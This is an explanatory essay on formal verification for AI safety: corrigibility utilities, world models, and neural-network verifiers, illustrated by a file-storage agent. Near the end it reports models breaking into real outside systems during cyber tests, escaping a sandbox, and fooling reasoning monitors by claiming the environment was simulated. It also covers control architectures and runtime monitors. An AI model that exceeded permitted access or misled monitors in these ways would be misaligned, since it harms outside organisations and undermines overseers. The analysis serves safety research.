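An agent could at least ask first and accept correction, even if nobody can define every kind of damage. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent that maximises the sum of five utilities:

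α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

They reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task, in that order of priority. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for violating a safety term.

In Nayebi's first theorem, which covers a single decision, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and keeps the impact penalty at zero. Waiting for approval follows almost directly from the design, because U₁ has the largest weight and is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval.

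The theorem doesn't establish that an approved action is harmless. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still leave people worse off on average. A further result rules this out if the human stops every action she should expect to be worse than a shutdown. To meet this condition, the storage agent's manager would have to judge thousands of deletions.

The low-impact term adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't observe everything:

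U₄ = −(1/k) × Σᵢ |E(uᵢ before the action) − E(uᵢ after it)|

One of the k auxiliary utilities uᵢ could be "the tax record is available". The expected values E depend on the agent's beliefs, so if the agent is wrongly certain that the record has a second copy, deleting it changes neither value and incurs no penalty. The comparison is also based on the assumption that the world stays the same when the agent does nothing, which is false in an account with retention rules.

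The proofs work for almost any choice of auxiliary utilities, so they can't ensure that the choice is a good one. In the theorems that allow for errors, any nonzero impact penalty counts as a failure. An approved deletion of rubbish is therefore a failure if the utilities depend on every file, and destroying the tax record is not a failure if none of them depends on it.

These later theorems bound the probability of failure when the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, but the theorems require a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. A developer can estimate an average error by testing, but it is much harder to rule out a large error on some unusual account.

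The theorem for tasks with many steps has an even more restrictive condition. Three safety margins must each exceed

2M × γ/(1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the first four weights and the largest possible task term. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄. But M is larger than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights. The condition therefore implies 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ has to be below 1/9. For such an agent, a reward ten steps away is worth less than a three-billionth of an immediate one. An agent that cares so little about the future is poorly suited to a storage job with 1,000 steps.

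The bound also grows quickly with the number of steps, T, because it contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹. With γ = 0.1 and only ten steps, this factor is about 1.1 billion, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny. The theorem also guarantees a net benefit to people, but only if every safe step has the highest possible expected task utility, and its formula then allows no error at all.

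Nayebi acknowledges some of the remaining work. The available signals for honesty and low impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and extending the low-impact term to open-ended sets of actions is still "ongoing work". For the storage agent, the paper's most useful idea may be to keep safety terms separate from the task reward, so that a large saving can't justify skipping the approval step. This separation is useful whether or not one accepts the theorems about long tasks.

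### Learned and hand-written specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate why specifications become harder to write in open-ended settings. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the user and the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

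Another option is to learn the specification from human judgements. The company could ask file owners about several thousand files and train a network to predict which others they would want to keep. Such a network could use clues that no engineer would think to write down. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data usually fit several different sets of preferences. For example, an owner may approve the deletion of an old draft because she doesn't need it or because she assumes that a backup exists. The learned model is also hard to inspect.

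The bigger problem arises when an agent optimises against the learned model. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the files the network approves for deletion is needed. If the agent deleted 10,000 approved files at random, the company would lose ten needed ones on average. But the agent looks for the largest savings, and the network's mistakes may be mostly huge archives that nobody has opened for years. If 500 of the 10,000 approved files that are most expensive to store are mistakes, the agent destroys 500 needed files, even though the network is as accurate as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

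Richens and colleagues prove a related limit for objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including reward models learned from human feedback. Under mild conditions, for every such objective, the environment can change in a way that makes the best policy potentially needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would be at least as useful and cause less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't help. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is, but it is a reason not to treat good behaviour in training as evidence that the agent has learned to avoid harm in general.

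Hand-written specifications are narrower, but people can read them and look for gaps. They can also be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can specify that a self-driving car must avoid collisions even if they can't specify what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Similarly, they can specify that a system must never delete the last copy of a file without defining which files are rubbish.

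The company can combine the two approaches by using the learned model only to forbid deletions that the hand-written rule would allow. If the model makes a mistake, the company either saves less or has only the hand-written rule to protect a file. The combination therefore gives the same guarantee as the hand-written rule alone.

AI may also help people find gaps in a rule before they approve it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. If a manager were choosing between "delete files unopened for three years" and "delete files whose owner agrees", the AI might show her the tax records. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as verification scales up. ARIA is funding research into tools that help people examine them. Such tools can show the manager the tax records, but she still has to know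 that the company needs them.

For files, the company can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the earlier backup rule and storing each backup for seven years. It then doesn't have to predict which files people will need. At the prices in the earlier example, storing the 625 terabytes of backups for that long would cost $210,000, a fifth of what the company saves by deleting the originals. Backups can't undo some kinds of damage, however, such as a leak.

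## Can the world be modelled well enough for a proof to hold in it?

Seven years of backups protect a tax record only if the backup system works the way the company thinks it does. The engineer proved that the storage agent never deletes an item without a backup, but the proof is about a mathematical description of that system. If the agent deletes a record that has a backup, and an administrator wipes the backup disks next year to reuse them, the company will lose the record even though the proof is still valid.

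Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that gaps like this rule out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats, at least in the near term. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. They disagree about whether engineers can limit a model's imperfections to harmless ones.

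### Mars landers, cars and cells

Dickson thinks a proof can establish facts about a program but not about a machine in the physical world, because a proof manipulates symbols. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. The verification didn't cover the landing itself, and a faulty transistor could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

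Dickson considers self-driving cars a good test case because they rely heavily on AI, lives depend on them, and companies have invested a lot in making them safe. Engineers verify properties of the car's internal model of the road, but no manufacturer supplies a proof that its cars won't crash. That standard is harsh, since another driver can hit a stationary car. A provable claim would have to be narrower, for example that the car always keeps enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as physics allows.

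He also thinks the worst threats are too complex to model. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple bacterial cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of a human body would also need to start from the body's actual state, which nobody can measure. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

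Both fields have since made progress. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole life cycle of a minimal bacterium, including its division. The 105-minute cycle took six days to compute on two graphics processors, and the simulated cycle's length was on average within two minutes of the real one's (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*). Even if human cells were this simple, simulating the 36 trillion in a human body in real time would take about 6 quadrillion such processors.

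*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map so far, that of a male fruit fly. It includes 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the cubic millimetre that an earlier project analysed. The programme working towards a map of a whole mouse brain is expected to take many years, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. A wiring map also doesn't record what the brain was doing at a given moment.

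Dickson is still right that nobody can simulate a person exactly. But the bacterium simulation succeeded partly because it averages the behaviour of molecules instead of following every atom, and it still gets the timing nearly right. This is some support for Ammann's view that a useful model can omit most of the detail, but weaker support for a guarantee, because the researchers repeatedly adjusted the simulation to fit experiments and have no proven limit on its error.

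### Accurate without being exact

Ammann's main reply is that a world model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the cloud provider's software applies retention rules at midnight. A world model that specifies this time becomes wrong if the provider moves the job to 10 p.m., while one in which the software may run at any moment stays correct. If the gatekeeper proves that a plan is safe under this vaguer model, the plan is safe whatever the schedule. The drawback is that the company must give up some harmless plans, such as shortening a rule for five minutes at noon.

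Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. In the simplest form, whenever the real system can move from state x to state x′ and a model state a describes x, the model must allow a step from a to some state a′ that describes x′. The model may also allow steps the real system can't take.

Moon and Varshney's two state machines had to satisfy a similar condition. Both machines were mathematical objects, so Dafny could check the match. Here the real storage system replaces one of them, and no proof checker can examine it. An engineer can derive some models from the laws of physics, but for the provider's software she must rely on documentation and tests.

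Overapproximation also answers part of the objection about starting conditions. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy never changes, and the first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). An engineer needs only an upper limit on the weight's starting energy to guarantee that it won't hit a wall. She doesn't have to know its position or speed, or predict its motion. But the guarantee no longer holds if somebody pushes the weight, because the model doesn't include pushes.

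A model of the world also has to account for people, who move things all the time. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They would therefore rather give the verifier a set of possible behaviours. In the earlier example, that set included anything the employees' permissions allowed, so the gatekeeper required the remaining copies to be locked.

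Fewer plans pass as the set gets wider. If it includes an administrator who removes the lock and deletes both copies, the gatekeeper has to reject every plan that deletes anything. The company must then either assume that no administrator will do this or use a lock that nobody can remove. The second option changes the world to fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples of successful handmade models, such as those for aircraft controllers, similarly come from environments that engineers know or can control.

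Under Ammann's reply, one commenter called it "risible" to claim that overapproximations could be both sound and informative. Another asked for a sketch of an overapproximation of human psychology, which an AI might learn to exploit. A third suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate anyone. That would be easy to check, but nobody knows the right number. Ammann proposes requiring the AI to prove that its solution is the only correct one, so that it can reveal at most one bit by answering or declining. Few open-ended tasks have a single correct answer, and the storage agent could choose among thousands of acceptable plans. In such cases she would instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

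### Proving something narrower

Dickson's virus example would require predicting everything a virus might do to a body. Ammann suggests proving only that it can't infect human cells. One would pair each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would wrongly reject some gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. It would also miss other routes to harm, including one Dickson mentions, the use of gene editing to insert a sequence directly into human DNA.

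Omohundro's version needs even less biology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he explained that he and Tegmark had in mind a DNA machine that makes only sequences approved by a group such as a biosafety board. A list of approved sequences, unlike a list of forbidden ones, also blocks dangerous sequences that nobody has identified yet, as long as the board makes no mistakes.

Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Those limits exclude a lot of what people mean by open-ended tasks. A critic complained in the comments that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about near-future AI in general when they discuss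 importance. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range. The storage job partly fits her criteria. Engineers understand what a delete command does, but whether the company will need a file next March may depend on one accountant.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection applies to every approach, since any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it any other way.

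Assumptions are unavoidable, but some methods need far fewer than others. To prove that a plan won't cause the archive to be lost, the company has to model every process that could delete it. To rely on a separate backup, the company only needs to know that the disk works, the copy is good and nobody will destroy it.

### Do dangerous plans require good world models?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can become powerful enough to threaten humanity, it is reasonable to assume that people can create sufficiently accurate world models. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which requires it to predict the effects of its actions well.

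However, planning takes much less knowledge than guaranteeing an outcome. An attacker trying to get into a company's network needs to find only one weak password, and can keep guessing until one works. Someone who wants to guarantee that nobody gets in has to consider every password and every other route. An AI could therefore be very good at reaching its goals without knowing enough to rule out all unwanted side effects.

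The AI's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form people can't read. Even if a network predicts the world very well, people can't audit its predictions the way they can audit a list of copies and retention rules. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having AI write world models as readable programs, but they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges.

A more basic problem with the argument is that an AI can cause an accident without having a good world model. The storage agent may destroy the archive because it doesn't know about the retention rule. The argument therefore applies better to an AI that deliberately seizes power than to unintended damage in general.

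### One wrong step in a thousand

By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a guarantee proved for the modelled world holds in the real one with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of steps and ε the highest chance of a modelling error at each. With ε = 0.001, that is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905 over 100 steps

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368 over 1,000 steps

The reasoning is that each step is free of modelling errors with probability at least 0.999, provided all earlier steps were. Multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound on the chance that every step is free of modelling errors. The agent has to stop after 105 steps to keep this bound above 0.9, and after 692 to keep it above one half.

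These results are lower bounds on the chance that a job ends without damage, so they don't imply that 63 percent of long jobs will end in damage. ε is an upper limit on the error rate, and many errors are harmless, such as underestimating by a minute how long it takes to compress a folder. A longer job gives the world model more chances to be wrong, so the guarantee gets weaker even if every job goes well.

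The multiplication in the formula is also valid only if the chance of an error at each step stays below ε when all earlier steps were correct. Suppose the company knows only that, at any given step, the world model is wrong in one job out of 1,000. The errors could all fall in the same jobs, because one account in 1,000 has a retention rule that is missing from the world model throughout. They could also be spread so that no job has more than one. Far more jobs would be free of modelling errors in the first case than in the second.

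| Steps in the job | No job has more than one error | Formula | All errors fall in the same jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.999 |

To find ε, the company has to compare the world model's predictions with what happens. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 correct predictions in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and 300,000 to show that it is below one in 100,000. The company therefore still needs testing even with a proof, but it can test the world model on employees' ordinary work, without risking any files, and reuse the results when it replaces the agent.

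The agent may do things that employees never do, and in searching for a plan that passes, it may find one that passes only because the world model is wrong. The model's error rate could therefore be much higher on accepted plans than on ordinary work.

Splitting the job into shorter blocks doesn't by itself raise the floor. Each block of 100 steps has a floor of 0.905, but the floor for all ten blocks is 0.905¹⁰, which is again about 0.368. Splitting helps only if the company can detect and repair errors between blocks. If it can do this for 99 of every 100 modelling errors, the chance of an irreparable error is at most one in 100,000 per step, and the floor for 1,000 steps rises to 0.990.

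Ammann describes a design that aims for this, called the black-box simplex architecture. It pairs an advanced controller, such as the storage agent, with a simpler and more cautious one. The verifier checks about two steps ahead that the cautious controller could still bring everything back to a safe state. If not, the cautious controller takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will stay safe for the whole job. This check would let the agent move a file but not delete its last copy. The verifier still needs a correct model of what the cautious controller can restore, but that model is much smaller than one of a company's operations over a year.

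Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she would add a runtime monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong. The same commenter who doubted overapproximations liked the idea but thought that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection is unfair when the guarantee depends on assumptions, because the monitor checks them, though it may detect a mistake only after the file is gone.

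### Tests that were supposed to be isolated

In 2026, an assumption about isolation failed at Anthropic. Developers test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during such tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic and the partner that built the tests discovered this only in a review in July, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

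Suppose someone had proved before these tests that no action by any possible model could affect an outside system, assuming that the practice network had no outside connection. Even a valid proof would have guaranteed nothing about these runs, because the assumption was false from the start. Moon and Varshney's guarantee would fail in the same way if an agent could bypass their verified layer.

The incidents also weaken the reply that world models make assumptions explicit, because this assumption was explicit in every prompt and still stayed wrong for months. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all internet access paths before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Even a small program that tried to reach an outside address before each run might have found the open connection.

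A proof could have been more useful if it had started from the network's actual settings. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine described in a proof is the one in front of them. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system on trusted hardware. For these tests, that would have meant checking that each machine was running the verified settings before the model received its task. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, so the idea of containing the models was sound.

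The mistake was closer to the last column of the table than to the formula, because one wrong setting affected whole runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. The mistake also shows why a floor is a poor forecast. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. But before the review, Anthropic couldn't have promised a rate anywhere near that low.

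The behaviour of one of the models suggests that an AI can be dangerous without an accurate world model. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into outside systems. It stopped when it realised its mistake. A wrong belief doesn't explain every case, though. When Anthropic replayed parts of another incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

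Monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case when Anthropic tested them, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A runtime monitor meant to catch errors in a world model therefore needs independent evidence, such as a record of connections leaving the network.

A system that is isolated at first can also escape later. Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A world model that assumes the sandbox is unbreakable leaves out such escapes. To cover them, someone would have to verify the sandbox's software, and the result would still depend on the hardware.

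Many useful tasks don't allow isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the misconfigured tests from an incident in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. The storage agent also needs access to the account it could damage. Before each job, the company could test part of its world model by deleting a dummy file and trying to restore it. This would reveal whether someone had switched off the 30-day recovery feature, but not whether a retention rule applied only to the finance folder.

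## Can anything useful be proved about the network itself?

The gatekeeper's proofs hold regardless of what the storage agent's network has learned, so they can't limit how often it misjudges a file. A proof about the network's weights could in principle limit those errors. Researchers have produced such proofs for about a decade, but mostly for small networks and for properties that have little to do with accidents.

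### Bounding the output layer by layer

Each node in a network multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A test runs the network on one set of inputs, while a verifier starts with a range for each input and computes which outputs are possible.

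The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, and every input lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, then

W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ y ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b

To find the lowest possible value, the verifier multiplies positive weights by the lowest inputs and negative weights by the highest. It then applies ReLU to both ends of the range and moves on to the next layer. The final range contains every possible output but may also include many that can't occur.

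An example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1. Two nodes each compute ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is the first node minus the second, so it is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1 and 1 for x1 − x2, then 0 and 1 for each node, and then −1 and 1 for the output. The output bounds are loose because the method does not track that the two nodes always have the same value.

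Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a more precise method, CROWN, which bounds each node with straight lines. If z = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the output is at most (z + 1)/2 − z/2 = ½, and by the same reasoning at least −½. The range is half as wide because z cancels out. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slope for each node.

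The advantage of tracking such connections grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the verification work between two graphics processors and, to save memory, used interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds. In networks with two layers of 256 nodes, this made almost no difference. With four layers, the bounds moved by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. The looser bounds were still valid, but a range hundreds of units wider will rarely be tight enough to prove anything.

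### Splitting into cases

A verifier can remove the remaining error by considering cases. If z is positive, both nodes in the example pass it on, and the output is z − z = 0. If z is negative, both nodes are 0 and so is the output. A verifier that treats the nodes separately also has to consider the two mixed cases, in which one node passes z on and the other outputs 0. Each is possible only when z = 0, so the output is again 0. This proves the exact answer, but it takes four cases for two nodes, and with n nodes there can be 2ⁿ cases.

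It can also split the range of each input into ten equal parts. This gives 100 small squares, and interval arithmetic on each shows that the output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With 100 parts per input, the range shrinks to ±0.02, but there are 10,000 squares. Ten parts for each of five inputs make 100,000 boxes, which a computer can manage. For an image with thousands of pixels, there would be far too many boxes to check.

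Modern verifiers combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. They first calculate bounds that take little compute, then split only the cases those bounds leave undecided. The tool α,β-CROWN does this for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Memory is often the limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 nodes take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any bounds.

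### From collision avoidance to image recognition

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, which were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Other dedicated tools at the time could verify only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

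Checking every combination of active and inactive nodes would have meant 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It allows node values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily during the search for a counterexample, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into active and inactive cases only when repairs aren't enough. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the nodes.

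The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At the 2026 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report these results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

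| Networks | Weights per network | Property | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice suits the described situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid predictions | 4,000 to 680,000 | Physical limits hold within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings don't change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
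| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has about a five-hundredth as many weights as Llama-3.3-70B, the largest language model for which BEAVER computed bounds. Some of VGG16's 18 properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

Smaller networks aren't always easier to verify, though. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. Language models use a design called the transformer, and the image-recognition transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. The team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

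The sentence classifiers are the most similar of these to the storage agent, but the proofs cover only the last step. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then shortened to 30 numbers. The verifier checks the classifier on a box that contains the numbers for all the rewordings the researchers generated. Another rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

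A guarantee also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main track. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Rounding causes some of the difficulty, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers run networks with limited precision. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

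### NP-completeness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Here the question is whether some input violates the property, and the evidence is that input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

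The proof starts from 3-SAT, a puzzle about logical formulas. A formula consists of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one node can check that clause:

ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3)

For each clause of a 3-SAT formula, the network can have a node that outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 otherwise. The sum of these outputs is the number of violated clauses, and a few more nodes can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when the network can output 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

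NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the hardest cases must be. For that, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks turns a formula with n variables and k clauses into a network with k + 2n hidden nodes. Because the network is so small, the hypothesis implies that the time needed to verify the hardest networks grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

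OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both have versions in the proof language Lean. The Anthropic algorithm runs in 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including the one for network verification, are therefore no longer supported.

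The NP-completeness result doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation wouldn't establish P = NP, the claim that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. An algorithm can take an enormous number of steps even if the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n. For example, one that took 2^√n steps would need 2^1,000 for a problem with a million variables.

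The result also doesn't make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily give a faster one for networks either, because translating a network's arithmetic into a formula may take many more variables than the network has nodes. The refutation removes a reason to think that much better verifiers are impossible, but nobody has yet used it to build one.

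These bounds concern the hardest networks, and developers can choose easier ones. Relusplitter, another VNN-COMP benchmark, makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. Conversely, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes results showing that, in principle, a network can closely imitate a given function and still be verifiable with even interval arithmetic, though it may be exponentially large.

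A practical version of this idea is certified training, which adjusts the weights so that the verifier's bounds stay tight. One network trained this way to classify small photographs was right on 83.5 percent of test images. For 66.0 percent, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay right even if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of the full range. For a similar network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. The second guarantee covers larger changes, but the network misclassifies 42.8 percent of unaltered test images.

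### Randomised smoothing

Another technique, randomised smoothing, avoids analysing the weights. The user adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common answer as the output of a "smoothed" classifier. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved how far an input can move before that output can change.

Suppose the noise on each input number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within distance

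R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The theorem holds because a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy versions only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change by at most a calculable amount, for any network.

The user has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 3,000 noisy runs all agree, then by the rule of three p is at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 3.1σ. Three million runs that all agree raise the radius only to 4.8σ. More noise would also increase the radius, but it hides details that the right answer may depend on.

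This method can handle far larger networks than α,β-CROWN because it needs only their outputs. But its guarantee covers only the vote, not the network that produces the votes, and every decision takes thousands of runs. The method also adds a little noise to lists of numbers, whereas file names and instructions are text, so a storage agent would need a different kind of randomness, such as replacing words, and a different theorem.

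### Why a robust network can still do damage

Most of the image properties above, and randomised smoothing, concern local robustness. If x₀ is an example whose correct class is c, the network must assign c to every input x with

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest permitted change. This is useful against attackers who alter an image slightly to fool a classifier. It is a poor substitute for a guarantee against damage. A storage agent that answers "delete" for every file is perfectly robust.

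The definition also requires somebody to know the right answer for x₀. If the agent wrongly classifies the laboratory's only copy of its measurements as rubbish, a robustness proof can show that it makes the same mistake for every similar file. A proof that covers files similar to 10,000 known ones doesn't cover a file unlike any of them. A guarantee is most likely to be needed for such a file, because nobody has tested the agent on anything like it.

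Sometimes a small change in the input should change the network's output. Suppose one input is the number of other copies of a file. When that number falls from one to zero, deleting the file goes from harmless to irreversible, so a network that ignored the change would be more dangerous even though it would be more robust.

The ACAS Xu properties are much closer to safety because they describe situations in which particular advice would be wrong. The company could do something similar with a small network that receives the number of other copies, the file's size and its age. A verifier could probably prove that this network never chooses "delete" when the number of other copies is zero, whatever the other inputs. But for files, the gatekeeper can enforce the same rule with one line of code. A proof about the network is more valuable for collision avoidance, where blocking bad advice isn't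 enough because the aircraft still needs good advice.

A language model receives text, with no separate input for how many copies of a file exist. That number may appear in a file listing, in an employee's note or nowhere. To prove that the model never deletes the last copy, someone would have to describe mathematically all the texts from which it should recognise that a copy is the last. Even a much faster verifier would need that description.

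### Proofs based on how a network works

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work without an explanation of why a network gives the right answer. Mechanistic interpretability aims to provide one by translating the weights into an algorithm people can understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs about a network's accuracy over all its inputs, rather than near a few examples.

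Researchers trained 151 small one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. A transformer divides its "attention" among the items in its input, and these networks learned a simple method of giving larger numbers more attention and copying the number that got the most. Any number got about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For example, if the input contained 12, 20, 40 and 41, the 41 would get about 77 percent of the attention and the 40 nearly all the rest.

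Gross and colleagues used 102 strategies to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on the network's weights, so they measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations.

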